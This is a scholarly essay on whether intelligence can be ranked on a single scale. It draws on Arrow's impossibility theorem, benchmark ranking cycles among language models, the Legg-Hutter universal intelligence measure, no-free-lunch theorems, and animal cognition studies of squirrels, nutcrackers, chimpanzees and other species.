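Suppose three agents, A, B and C, are compared on three tasks. A beats C on tasks 1 and 2, C beats B on tasks 1 and 3, and B beats A on tasks 2 and 3. Each agent therefore beats one rival on two of the three tasks and loses to the other on two. This could not happen on a single scale, because if A is above C and C is above B, then A must be above B. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same problem in elections in 1785.

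The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem isn't limited to majority rule. No rule for combining voters' rankings of candidates into one overall ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. D'Ambrosio and Hedden, in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, apply his theorem to words such as "healthier" and "more intelligent". The underlying abilities take the place of the voters, and the people or machines being compared take the place of the candidates. The table lists each condition with a rule that becomes possible if we drop that condition.

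| Condition | What it requires | A rule that becomes possible without it |
|---|---|---|
| Order only | The rule uses who beats whom on each task, never by how much | Weighted averages |
| Complete and consistent ranking | Any two agents are comparable, and if A is at least level with B and B with C, then A is at least level with C | Dominance, if some pairs can go unranked; majority rule, if cycles are acceptable |
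| All patterns allowed | The rule gives an answer for every possible pattern of scores | Majority rule, used only on patterns that produce no cycles |
| Unanimity | An agent that is better on every task ranks higher | Calling all agents equal |
| Independence | The order of two agents depends only on their own scores | Adding up each agent's finishing positions |
| No dictator | No single task settles every comparison on which the agents differ | Ranking by one task and using the others to break ties |

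For three or more agents and any finite number of tasks greater than one, no rule meets all of these conditions. The theorem applies just as well to "healthier" and "more democratic", which people use meaningfully, so it doesn't support Kelly's claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. D'Ambrosio and Hedden conclude that at least one of the conditions must be false of most such words.

They consider unanimity almost beyond dispute. They also find it reasonable to rule out a dictator, since otherwise the slightest advantage in one ability would outweigh any disadvantage in all the others. They are a little less sure about independence.

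They use "intelligent" as an example of how someone might object to allowing all patterns of ability. A person with superb verbal ability and terrible spatial reasoning may be so rare that a rule can ignore the case. This is plausible for people, but AI systems can have very uneven profiles, and a rule for comparing them with people has to handle those cases. Even for people, the objection avoids the impossibility only in limited cases, because several weaker versions of the condition also lead to it.

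D'Ambrosio and Hedden think the best options are to use more information than how agents rank on each ability, or to give up on a ranking that is both complete and consistent. Majority rule and dominance both take the second option. Majority rule can produce cycles, in which one agent is better than a second, the second better than a third, and the third better than the first, and few philosophers accept that this is possible. Dominance never produces cycles, but it leaves two agents unranked whenever each is better at something. D'Ambrosio and Hedden think this happens far too often to match how people talk.

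If we can measure how far apart agents are on each task, rather than only rank them, and can compare a gap on one task with a gap on another, we can take a weighted average of their scores. If every ability has a scale with a real zero, we can also multiply the scores, after raising each to a power that reflects its importance. Multiplying lowers the squirrel's standing much more than averaging does. The squirrel scores 0 for language, so its product is 0 if language has any weight, and the person ranks first even if cache recall has 99% of the weight.

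Tests of different abilities may also use different kinds of scale. The number of caches an animal finds has a real zero, a chess rating has meaningful gaps but an arbitrary zero, and a judge's ranking of essays has only an order. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (Hedden and Nebel, 2024) discusses a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya that appears to rule out any acceptable way of combining such scales. A researcher could discard information until every test gives only an order, or make up distances for the tests that lack them, but both are hard to justify. Hedden and Nebel argue that the theorem relies on too strict a view of measurement, which would make an overall comparison possible, but they don't say which method of combining the scales is right.

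Counting successes avoids the problem of units. The linguist Galit Sassoon has suggested that "intelligent" works this way, so that a person is intelligent if they reach the required standard on enough abilities, and at least as intelligent as another person if they reach it on at least as many. D'Ambrosio and Hedden object that two people who reach the standard on the same abilities would count as equally intelligent, even if one of them were better at every ability. A headline such as "AI beats humans on seven tests out of ten" has the same weakness, because it could be true of two systems even if one scored far higher than the other on all ten.

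Once a rule can use more than rank order, many rules are usually acceptable, each with different weights. D'Ambrosio and Hedden therefore think comparisons like "healthier" are vague in the way "tall" is. Suppose a long line of people all have slightly worse muscles and joints than Bill, but their hearts get gradually stronger from one end of the line to the other. The person with the weakest heart is clearly less healthy than Bill and the person with the strongest is clearly healthier, but there is no obvious point where the answer changes.

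D'Ambrosio and Hedden count a comparison as definitely true if it is true under every acceptable rule. This is close to the test at the end of the last section, which asked whether one agent is ahead under every set of weights that someone could seriously defend. In unclear cases, such as Einstein and Beethoven, they are inclined to say that one was at least as intelligent as the other, but that it is vague which. Someone who thinks intelligence has only a partial ranking would say that neither was at least as intelligent as the other.

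### How often AI benchmarks run into the problem

Arrow proved only that every rule fails on some possible pattern of scores, and those patterns might be rare in practice. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) looked for them in published results for 23 language models on MMLU, a set of exam questions covering 57 subjects. They used six measures as the voters. Four were slightly different ways of marking answers right or wrong, and the other two were running time and output length, where less counted as better. They tested 3,486 settings, each pairing one of 83 sets of models with one of 42 sets of measures.

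The researchers found a real cycle on the formal logic questions, where each of three models beat the next on two of three measures (accuracy, speed and brevity). GPT-4 was more accurate than Qwen1.5 and gave shorter answers, Qwen1.5 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 and faster, and GPT-3.5 was faster than GPT-4 and gave shorter answers. They found similar cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

Adding up finishing positions avoids cycles, but it can make the order of two models depend on a third. On the world history questions, Claude 3 Opus ranked above GPT-3.5 until the researchers added Llama 2 to the comparison. GPT-3.5 then moved ahead, although neither model's results had changed. The researchers found reversals like this in 44 subjects.

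Some patterns of scores, such as single-peakedness, make cycles impossible. Scores are single-peaked if the models can be arranged in a line so that each measure's scores fall steadily on either side of its best model. On questions about human ageing, for example, a newer version of GPT-4 was the most accurate, GPT-3.5 was the fastest, and an older GPT-4 gave the shortest answers. These scores are single-peaked with the older GPT-4 in the middle of the line. Majority rule ranks the older GPT-4 first because it beats each of the others on two of the three measures. With an odd number of measures, single-peakedness guarantees that majority rule gives a consistent ranking.

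Gordienko and colleagues found single-peaked scores in every subject in 1,426 of the 3,486 settings, or 41%. In 1,620 settings, every subject fitted at least one of the three patterns they tested for. Any of these patterns is enough to prevent cycles, but majority rule can also avoid cycles without them. It gave a consistent ranking in about 94% of all combinations of subject and setting, compared with 67% for random rankings.

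A single-peaked line puts the models in order the way the left-right line in politics orders candidates. Different voters prefer different places on the political line, and neither end is the top, so this kind of order is not a scale of intelligence.

The success rate is also high largely because four of the six measures are versions of accuracy. When the researchers used only accuracy measures, the scores were single-peaked in every subject in 411 of 415 settings, but when they included speed or length, the share fell to a third. With one accuracy measure plus both speed and length, majority rule gave a consistent ranking in 81% of cases. On OpenML, a different collection of machine-learning results, only 4 of 80 datasets fitted any of the three patterns, although majority rule still produced a good ranking on 40.

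This is encouraging for people choosing a model, but it is only indirect evidence about ranking intelligence. The study combined accuracy with speed and length within one subject at a time. It didn't combine separate rankings for mathematics, law and history, which would be closer to combining abilities.

### Scoring an agent on every possible task

The Legg-Hutter score, which covers every task that a computer program could define, is another weighted sum. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, write the formula as

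$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $\pi$ is the agent, or more exactly the rule by which it chooses its next action from everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is an environment, which means a task together with the rewards it pays.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward has a fixed limit.
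- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, averaging over chance.
- $K(\mu)$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Computer scientists call this its Kolmogorov complexity.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the agent's level of intelligence. The sign $\sum$ means adding up the weighted rewards from every environment in $E$.

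Each extra bit in the program that describes an environment halves that environment's weight. A 10-bit program gives a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit program gives about one in a million. A system that plays superb chess but can do nothing else gets a very low score, because the rules of chess take many bits to write down and the system fails at all the simpler tasks.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no procedure can find the shortest program in every case. Legg and Veness approximated it by generating random programs and using them as test environments for agents. They used a language with eight basic commands and added one for random events. They ran each program twice, once with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero on average.

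The weights in the formula still depend on a human choice, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in, or technically on the "reference machine" that runs it. Legg and Veness point out that a machine resembling Lisp, a programming language built around lists, would give more weight to tasks that lists describe neatly. One resembling Prolog, a language for logical rules, would favour tasks with a logical structure.

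Changing the machine changes the length of any description by at most a fixed amount, because a program for one machine can run on another with a translator attached. But a translator only 20 bits long could change a weight by a factor of about a million.

Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that changing the reference machine can take an agent from the highest possible score to nearly zero. They began with AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on a given reference machine. They then described an environment that gives no reward forever if an agent starts with the same action as AIXI, and the maximum reward forever if it starts with any other. A second reference machine can be chosen to give this one environment 99.9% of the total weight. On that machine, AIXI scores no more than 0.001, and any agent that starts differently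 scores at least 0.999.

They also proved that, conversely, for any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, there is a reference machine on which it scores as close as you like to the maximum. The order of two agents can therefore depend entirely on the choice of machine. Hutter, who helped prove this, also helped invent the measure.

The machines in these proofs are rigged, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but nobody has found a good definition of a natural one. A researcher could require a machine with short translators to and from some standard machine, but would then have to choose the standard. Legg and Veness expected an ordinary choice of machine to affect the results without making the test useless. They also suggested that a machine modelled on the real world would weight each challenge by how likely an agent is to meet it. This seems sensible, but it gives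 up on finding weights that don't depend on the agent's environment.

So the formula can't give one correct ranking. But nobody could seriously defend the weights from a rigged machine, so these proofs give no reason to doubt that the person ranks above the squirrel.

### Infinitely many voters

Arrow's theorem applies only to a finite number of voters. In *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, Samuel Alexander (2019) avoids it by treating the infinitely many computable environments as voters, which lets him compare agents without giving them scores. Each environment votes for whichever agent earns more reward in it, regardless of the margin. He defends ignoring the margin by arguing that every environment has a twin that is identical except that all its rewards are 10,000 times larger.

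The votes then need a rule for which groups of environments are large enough to decide the result. Alexander uses an ultrafilter, which is a list of winning groups with these properties:

1. The empty group never wins.
2. Adding environments to a winning group leaves it winning.
3. If two groups win, the environments they have in common also form a winning group.
4. Of any group and the group of all the remaining environments, one wins.

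The rule about overlaps prevents cycles. If A beats B on every task in one winning group, and B beats C on every task in another, then A beats C on every task the groups share. Those shared tasks also form a winning group, so A ranks above C. The overlap of two ordinary majorities, however, may not be a majority. In the table of three agents, A beats C on tasks 1 and 2, and C beats B on tasks 1 and 3, but these majorities share only task 1.

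With a finite number of environments and a list with these properties, one environment always determines the whole ranking. Samuel Alexander argues that this would be a bad test of intelligence, because someone could record a good agent's moves in that environment and build a second agent that replays them without looking at anything. Nothing is random in his set-up, so both agents would get the same score. With infinitely many environments, there are ultrafilters for which no single environment determines the ranking. These still give a complete ranking of all agents, with no cycles.

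Mathematicians have proved that such ultrafilters exist and that nobody can write one down. So there are many complete rankings of this kind, but we can't use any of them to find out whether a surgeon is more intelligent than a chatbot.

Suppose one agent is a brilliant chess player, another is a brilliant novelist, and a third plays like the chess player when it sees a chessboard and writes like the novelist everywhere else. Alexander proves that in his rankings the third agent must be exactly level with one of the other two, because either the chess environments or the rest form a winning group. Most people would call it more capable than either. His method gets a complete ranking partly by giving no credit for breadth, which is a large part of what people mean by general intelligence. He accepts that the method treats intelligence as more uniform than it is.

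### What the no-free-lunch theorems imply

People often cite the no-free-lunch theorems, which came up in the dispute between LeCun and Hassabis, to argue that no method can be good at everything. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a version that needs only counting. For example, a hidden rule might assign a whole number from 0 to 18 to each whole number from 0 to 18. A learner sees that the rule assigns 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and has to predict what it assigns to 0.

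The learner hasn't seen what the rule assigns to the other 16 numbers, so 19<sup>16</sup> rules (about 288 quintillion) fit what it knows. Exactly one nineteenth of them assign 0 to 0, another nineteenth assign 1 to 0, and so on. If all these rules are equally likely, then 0, the guess most people would make, is no more likely to be right than any other, and even a genius does no better than someone guessing at random.

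Experience with earlier problems can't help if every sequence of problems is also equally likely. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with imaginary creatures, each born with a fixed rule, that survive a day only if their rule gives the right answer to that day's question. If the first generation contains every possible rule in equal numbers, the creatures that survive three days do no better than chance on the fourth. Natural selection has removed the creatures that got any of the first three questions wrong, but the survivors' rules are still evenly split among the possible answers to the fourth.

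So if we average over all logically possible problems and count them equally, every learner ties, including Einstein and the die. This is a complete ranking of sorts, but it has no bearing on whether Einstein would do better on the problems people face.

The result depends on counting all problems equally, including those with no pattern to find. For problems that involve searching for the highest value, Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) explain in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* that the theorem holds exactly when every rearrangement of the same values is equally likely. For a mountain range, for example, the real map would have to be no more likely than one with the heights shuffled at random. On shuffled maps, a climber who always heads uphill takes as long on average to find the summit as one who always heads downhill. Real mountains have high ground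 near their peaks, so heading uphill usually works better.

*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise argues that intelligence is useful only in a world with some regularities. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) says that how much the no free lunch theorems matter in practice depends on how well a learner's assumptions fit the problems that come up. A learner that prefers simple patterns will do well on data that contain them.

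The theorems do show that no method can be general without assumptions about the tasks it will face. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes that any claim about general learning presupposes a particular range of tasks, even if that range is unstated. Assuming some structure in the tasks does not always help much. Everitt and colleagues gave more weight to problems that a short program could generate, much as Legg and Hutter do, and proved that some search methods then beat others. But the advantage was small, and no method that a computer could run did much better than searching at random.

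Preferring simple patterns also means choosing a language again, because any pattern has a short description in a language designed for it. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore propose favouring patterns that are easy to reach from the information one already has. For example, the text of *Hamlet* is long, but a reader who owns a copy can identify all of it by its title. This is a reasonable standard for a predictor, but it depends on the information the predictor starts with, which differs between a person and a squirrel.

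### Dominance on a smaller set of tasks

Dominance doesn't require weights, a reference machine or an ultrafilter, but it also fails to rank agents if the set of tasks is large enough. Leike and Hutter's other main result is that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments.

Their proof constructs an exception for any pair of agents. Suppose agent X appears to dominate agent Y. At some point the two must act differently, or they would get the same rewards everywhere. An environment can lead both agents to that point, then give the maximum reward for ever if the agent does what Y would do, and no reward for ever if it does anything else. Y beats X there, so X doesn't dominate Y. Even the much faster copy of a person from the last section doesn't dominate the original, because a computer could easily run an environment that gives lower rewards for quick answers.

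Environments like these exist only to reward one agent for being itself, and hardly anyone has them in mind when asking who is more intelligent. If we leave them out, one agent can again dominate another. In the table of four tasks, neither the person nor the squirrel dominates the other, but without cache recall, the person wins every remaining task (planning, tool-making and language). Every weighted average of those three tasks then puts the person first, and so does majority rule or any other rule that ranks an agent first when it wins every task.

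Shorter lists generally make dominance more likely. With three independent abilities instead of ten, the chance that one of two agents is ahead on everything rises from 1 in 512 to 1 in 4. But what is on the list matters too. The trap in Leike and Hutter's proof is a very simple environment, and they point out that dominance also fails on some much smaller sets of environments that include such traps.

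Removing abilities from the list also makes it easy to choose the result. If someone removed planning, tool-making and language instead, the squirrel would dominate the person. The list therefore needs a criterion that doesn't depend on who wins, such as whether doing a task very well gives an agent influence over the world.

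## What experiments on animals show about ranking species

The squirrel's scores in the earlier tables were invented, but biologists have tested real squirrels. The squirrel is the critics' favourite example of an animal that beats people at something. Kelly (2017) writes that a squirrel can remember "the exact location of several thousand acorns for years".

### What squirrels remember

According to Scientific American's *Do Squirrels Remember Where They Buried Their Nuts?*, one squirrel can bury up to 3,000 nuts in a season. It could find them again without remembering where they are, either by smell or by digging in the sort of place where it usually buries things. Biologists long assumed that grey squirrels found their nuts by smell.

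Jacobs and Liman (1991), in *Grey squirrels remember the locations of buried nuts*, tested that assumption on eight hand-raised male squirrels. Each squirrel buried about ten hazelnuts alone in an outdoor arena, and the researchers then dug the nuts up. Two, four or twelve days later, they buried fresh nuts in the squirrel's own sites and in an equal number of sites chosen by other squirrels. No squirrel had touched the fresh nuts, so an animal relying on smell alone had no reason to prefer its own sites.

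The squirrels preferred their own sites, even when another squirrel's nut was closer. After two days they dug up an average of 2.7 nuts from their own sites for each one from another squirrel's, although the area they searched held only 1.3 of their own sites for each of another squirrel's. After four or twelve days the figures were 2.3 and 1.6. They also dug up at least one nut from another squirrel's site in every trial, so they were probably using smell as well.

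This is good evidence of memory, but only for about ten places and twelve days. In a later study by the biologist Isabel MacDonald, grey squirrels remembered 24 nuts for up to 62 days, while red squirrels seemed to forget theirs after 34 days, according to Wildlife Online's *Squirrel Food & Feeding* (2021). MacDonald tested only a handful of animals.

It is hard to say how much squirrels rely on memory to find their nuts outside an experimental arena. Popular Science's *How squirrels actually find all their buried nuts* describes a field experiment in which researchers made decoy stores and swapped turf between them and the real ones, so that the decoys smelled like real stores. The squirrels almost always ignored the decoys.

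In *Cues Used for Localizing Food by the Gray Squirrel (Sciurus carolinensis)*, McQuade, Williams and Eichenbaum (1986) trained squirrels to find sunflower seeds marked by a colour, an odour and a location, and then changed one of the three at a time. The squirrels relied most on what they could see and least on odour. But the odours came from the seeds' surroundings, so the experiment doesn't show how well a squirrel can smell a nut.

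Smell also works better in some weather. Robin and Jacobs report in *The socioeconomics of food hoarding in wild squirrels* (2022) that wild chipmunks steal more of each other's seeds when the air is humid. A test of finding buried food could therefore give the same animal different scores on dry and humid days.

The "for years" part of Kelly's claim is doubtful because squirrels store nuts for only one winter. Robin and Jacobs point out that acorns and hickory nuts sprout within months of burial. Squirrels sometimes bite out the tip of an acorn first, which stops it sprouting, but they are still storing it for the same winter. Researchers who put radio tags on acorns found that squirrels moved them several times, and each move would give the squirrel a newer memory to work from. Jacobs told Scientific American that squirrels are out "rehearsing" every day.

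Squirrels can remember some things for much longer. Five grey squirrels recalled how to open a puzzle box after almost two years, according to the science news site Refractor, though they were remembering one technique rather than thousands of locations.

Kelly's figure is far from what anyone has shown. Experiments support memory for about two dozen places over two months. A person who had buried 24 nuts and needed them to survive the winter might do just as well.

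### A better example than the squirrel

Clark's nutcracker, a relative of the crow from the mountains of western North America, comes much closer to what Kelly describes. Balda and Kamil, in *Linking Life Zones, Life History Traits, Ecology, and Spatial Cognition*, estimate that in a good year one bird buries 22,000 to 33,000 pine seeds in more than 7,000 places. Milius, in *Where'd I Put That?*, gives the same number of seeds but at most 2,500 places. The first estimate implies three to five seeds per hole and the second about nine to thirteen. Both are possible, since nutcrackers put one to 14 seeds in a hole, and either way the bird has thousands of holes to find.

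Nutcrackers come back for their stored seeds many months later, often through snow. *Behavioural and neural bases of orientation* gives a range of 7 to 11 months in the wild. In Balda and Kamil's laboratory, the birds still found their stores after 285 days, but were much more accurate at 10 and 60 days than at 150 or 250.

Smell can't explain how the birds find their seeds. When experimenters moved the objects surrounding a store, the birds missed their seeds by about 20 cm because they were steering by those objects. Balda and Kamil also describe birds whose internal clocks were set wrong by artificial lighting. Nutcrackers and jays use the sun as a compass, which only works if they know the time, and these birds dug in the places expected from the error in their clocks.

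Nobody has directly counted how many places a nutcracker can remember. In laboratory studies, the birds typically made 15 or 25 stores. *Examination of long-term visual memorization capacity in the Clark's nutcracker (Nucifraga columbiana)* (2018) notes that no laboratory had directly tested the species' visual memory capacity before, and it reports on just two birds. Researchers infer the figure of thousands from how many holes the birds dig and the fact that they live on the contents all winter. The inference is reasonable, since nutcrackers find seeds in about 80% of the holes they probe.

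The evidence about humans is even weaker. According to Milius, Balda once had a graduate student hide seeds and look for them 30 days later. The student found about half as many as a bird usually does. One student, who presumably had never depended on buried seeds for food, is too small a sample to represent people in general, but it would be surprising if most people could find seeds hidden in thousands of holes without a map.

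### The chimpanzee and the students

*Working Memory of Numerals in Chimpanzees* (2007), by Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa of Kyoto University, compared human memory with a chimpanzee's more carefully. Ayumu, a young chimpanzee, had learned to touch the numerals 1 to 9 on a screen in ascending order. In the hardest version of the task, five numerals appeared for a fraction of a second before white squares covered them, and Ayumu had to touch the squares in the same order.

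When the numerals stayed on the screen for 650 milliseconds, Ayumu and a group of university students both got about 80% of trials right. At 210 milliseconds, which is too short for the eyes to move around the screen, the students fell to about 40% and Ayumu stayed near 80%. Ayumu's mother, Ai, had worked with numerals for much longer, but her accuracy, like the students', fell as the exposures got shorter.

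Ayumu had practised the task a great deal and the students hadn't. Alan Silberberg and David Kearns (2009) therefore gave two people extended practice, and both reached Ayumu's accuracy at the shortest exposure. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson (2010) also trained people and concluded that there was no good evidence of a chimpanzee advantage.

Ayumu still beat the students who took the original test, so he would rank first by current skill, though not by performance after similar training. This difference matches Chollet's distinction between skill and learning. Neither comparison is strong evidence about the two species, because one involves a single outstanding chimpanzee and the other a few volunteers.

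### Why a fair test is so hard

Practice is only one possible difference between species in a test. Balda and Kamil warn that one species may cope better with captivity, respond differently to the apparatus, or be better at taking tests. For example, Milius reports that in his first experiment, Balda let a nutcracker bury seeds in a sandy floor, dug them up, and sent the bird back in to look for them. The bird never buried a seed for him again, so anyone who scored it on later trials would have recorded a total failure of memory.

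Other animals are hard to test at all. Steller's jays bury thousands of seeds a year, but Balda and Kamil know little about their memory because the birds do badly in cages. Jacobs and Liman had to feed each squirrel until it was full before it would bury anything, then keep it hungry before testing whether it could find the nuts. Bodies matter too, since reaching around an obstacle is a different task for an animal with hands than for one with a beak.

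In *Brain and Intelligence in Vertebrates* (1982), the psychologist Euan Macphail argued that experiments had not ruled out the null hypothesis that all vertebrates other than humans are equally intelligent. A goldfish might do worse than a rat because it sees the apparatus poorly, wants the food less, or can't easily make the required movement. He attributed humans' advantage to language.

Macphail was right that one failed test proves very little. His hypothesis is hard to refute, because a defender can always suggest another difference in senses or motivation. But researchers can make such explanations less plausible by changing only the ability they are testing.

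Balda and Kamil describe experiments that did this with four species of seed-storing birds: nutcrackers, pinyon jays, western scrub jays and Mexican jays. In one, a bird saw a coloured spot on a screen and later had to peck the other colour. In the next, the same birds used the same screen but had to remember where the spot had been. The table gives the results of both experiments and of two earlier tests.

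| Test | Species that did best | Species that did worst |
|---|---|---|
| Finding their own buried seeds | Nutcracker and pinyon jay | Scrub jay and Mexican jay |
| Avoiding holes they had already emptied | Nutcracker and pinyon jay | Scrub jay and Mexican jay |
| Remembering a position on a screen | Nutcracker | The three jays |
| Remembering a colour on a screen | Pinyon jay and Mexican jay | Nutcracker and scrub jay |

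If nutcrackers were better at using screens, or more intelligent overall, they should have come first on colour as well. Balda and Kamil conclude that general intelligence can't explain the nutcrackers' lead. The experiment shows that their large advantage at remembering places disappears when the birds have to remember colours. It doesn't establish that the order of the species reverses, because none of the differences on colour was statistically significant.

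Milius describes a similar pattern within a single species. Chickadees from Alaska stored about twice as many seeds as those from Colorado and needed a quarter as many tries to find each one, but the two groups were equally good at learning which colour went with food.

These results support the critics' view that animals have different mixes of abilities. They count against Macphail on spatial memory, although a difference in one specialised ability is not a difference in general intelligence, which is what he doubted.

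### Giving many species the same test

In *Scala Naturae* (1969), William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell criticized psychologists for still arranging fish, rats, cats, monkeys and people in a row and treating the row as a history of how intelligence evolved. The title refers to the medieval "scale of nature", a ladder with humans near the top. Hodos and Campbell pointed out that living rats are not the ancestors of living monkeys. The two share a common ancestor, and both lines have changed since, so the differences between them can't show how one evolved into the other.

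That was a serious mistake in the psychology of the time. But neither that mistake nor Kelly's complaint about the ladder of evolution prevents anyone from ranking living species by how well they do on a test.

The family tree does help explain where abilities come from. Pinyon jays are closer relatives of scrub jays than of nutcrackers, but they depend on buried seeds almost as much as nutcrackers do, and in most of these tests their memory for places is closer to the nutcrackers'. Balda and Kamil take this as evidence that relying on buried seeds through hard winters shaped the ability in both pinyon jays and nutcrackers.

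In the largest attempt to give many animals the same test, Evan MacLean and colleagues (2014) tested 567 animals from 36 species. *The comparative science of "self-control"* describes their two tasks. In one, an animal learned that food was always in the same place, then watched the experimenter move it, and had to search in the new place. In the other, it learned to take food from an opaque cylinder by reaching in from the side. The experimenters then swapped in a transparent cylinder, and the animal had to keep reaching in from the side instead of grabbing straight at the visible food.

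Species with bigger brains did better, and total brain size predicted success better than anything else the researchers examined. The size of the groups the animals lived in predicted little. Since brain size is a single number, this looks like some support for a single scale.

Later work has weakened that support. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that three members of the crow family matched the apes on the cylinder task despite having far smaller brains. *Cats Parallel Great Apes and Corvids in Motor Self-Regulation* reports a similar result for cats, and concludes that performance depends on the size of the apparatus rather than the size of the brain.

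Parrots solve difficult problems in other tests but did unexpectedly poorly on the cylinder task. Kabadayi, Krasheninnikova and colleagues (2017), in *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation*, asked whether the low scores reflected the parrots' ability or a flaw in the task.

*Self-control has a social role in primates* reanalyses the task with the moved food and concludes that this kind of self-control is unique to monkeys and apes. They were the only group to do better than chance, and the only one in which brain size was related to success. However, the comparison included only three species of bird and one of rodent, so their failure to beat chance is weak evidence that birds and rodents lack the ability.

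It is also unclear how much either task has to do with self-control in the usual sense of giving up a small reward now for a larger one later. Stopping a hand or a beak from bumping into plastic is a much simpler skill. Giving 36 species the same two tests is an achievement, but the results rank the species on one simple skill rather than on intelligence.

Robert Deaner, Carel van Schaik and Valen Johnson found some support for a single ranking of non-human primates in *Do Some Taxa Have Better Domain-General Cognition than Others?* (2006). They combined published results from nine kinds of experiment on 24 genera, or groups of closely related species. Some genera did better than others across the different kinds of experiment, with orangutans and chimpanzees near the top. They found almost no sign that particular genera were especially good at particular kinds of task.

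This is the best evidence for the kind of line that Kelly says doesn't exist, but it covers only primates. Most primates have hands, forward-facing eyes and a taste for fruit, which makes it easier to test them fairly. The octopus and the blue whale on Kelly's list would be much harder to test with the same method. *General Intelligence in Another Primate* adds that correlations across species may come from a shared mechanism, as in people, or from something irrelevant that varies between the species.

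Rankings are less consistent when the tests include social skills. Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. On tasks about the physical world, such as tracking hidden objects and comparing quantities, children and chimpanzees both averaged about 68%, and orangutans 59%. On social tasks, such as copying a solution or following someone's gaze, the children averaged 74% and both ape species averaged about 35%.

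The primatologist Frans de Waal and others objected that the children had a parent in the room and a tester of their own species, while the apes were tested by a human through a barrier. This could explain part of the gap on the social tasks, though the chimpanzees were also tested by humans on the physical tasks and did as well as the children there. The result also depends on the age of the humans tested, since adults would presumably have beaten the chimpanzees on nearly everything and newborn babies would have lost.

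Other researchers later gave a similar battery of tests to macaques and baboons. *A Modular Mind?* reports that one general ability could not explain the differences between species, so the researchers had to look at separate kinds of task. That conflicts with Deaner's result, perhaps because of the choice of tests. A battery that includes gestures and gazes gives species more opportunities to differ in which kinds of task they do well.

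### Do abilities go together within a species?

Ranking species would seem more natural if individual animals that were good at one thing were usually good at others, as people tend to be. Researchers check this by giving several tests to animals of the same species and looking for a general factor, a single number that summarises how strongly the scores are correlated.

*Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* reports that searches for a general cognitive factor in animals have mostly succeeded. In mice, scores on five learning tasks were all positively correlated, and the first factor accounted for 38–43% of the variation. Most of the birds tested so far show a similar pattern, but two factors were needed to explain song sparrows' scores. *A Modular Mind?* describes a study of chimpanzees in which one factor was also not enough.

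A share of 40% is modest, because the first factor, as the largest of five, would account for at least 20% even if the five tasks were unrelated. If every pair of tasks has the same correlation *r*, the share is (1 + 4*r*)/5, so a correlation of only 0.25 produces 40%. With a correlation that low, you can predict very little about an animal's score on one task from its score on another.

Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, combined 555 such correlations and found an average of about 0.19. They consider this fairly weak support for general intelligence in animals, and they warn that factor methods can mislead when researchers apply them badly.

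Studies that compare animals' performance across tasks typically test fewer than 20 animals. Even with 20, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 before researchers can be reasonably confident that it isn't zero. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, a study of pheasants, reviews three earlier studies that each compared 15 pairs of tasks, in which 8, 6 and 12 of the correlations were below 0.25. Even very similar colour tests were only weakly related in the pheasants, which suggests that a single test is a noisy measure of any ability. Noise lowers correlations, so the true ones may be somewhat higher than 0.19.

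Even a strong general factor within each species wouldn't be enough to rank the species. The nutcrackers that are best at remembering places could also be the best at remembering colours, while nutcrackers as a whole beat jays only on places. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* makes the general point that the factor describes a population, not an individual. A score calculated from one population can't simply be compared with a score from another, even if both took the same tests.

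### What human power shows

Defenders of a single scale point to a different kind of evidence, the power humans have over other species. Whatever nutcrackers can do, people build cities and decide whether the birds keep their forests. Some writers on AI risk argue that humans control what happens to chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, not because they are stronger, and that people should therefore be careful about building something more intelligent than themselves.

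Carlsmith calls this argument "suggestive, but far from airtight". He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. One species can therefore be much more intelligent than another without gaining any control over it.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that individual humans are not clever enough to survive in most places where humans live. They survive there because each generation inherits tools and techniques that no one person could have invented, improves them a little, and passes them on.

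Henrich cites as evidence the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of supplies in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha lived there comfortably, partly on a fern called nardoo. The explorers learned to gather and grind it but seem to have skipped other steps that make it safe to live on. They ate large amounts, grew weaker and died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. The explorers had brains as good as anyone's but lacked the knowledge the Yandruwandha had built up over many generations.

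One disaster doesn't establish the theory, and hunger and exhaustion would have harmed the explorers whatever they ate. Lewis Dean and colleagues (2012) tested the idea more directly by giving groups of children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys a puzzle box with three stages, each of which built on the one before and gave a better reward. Only 1 of 33 chimpanzees reached the last stage in 30 hours, and no capuchin reached it in 53 hours. In five of eight groups of children, at least two children reached it within two and a half hours. The children taught and copied each other and shared their rewards, which the chimpanzees and capuchins hardly did.

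Human control over other species grew too quickly for rising individual intelligence to explain it. People with brains much like ours have existed for perhaps 300,000 years, but farming is only about 12,000 years old, and most of the technology that gives humans this control is far newer. Carlsmith notes that a single human without education or help would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, and that the most powerful human agents have always been groups.

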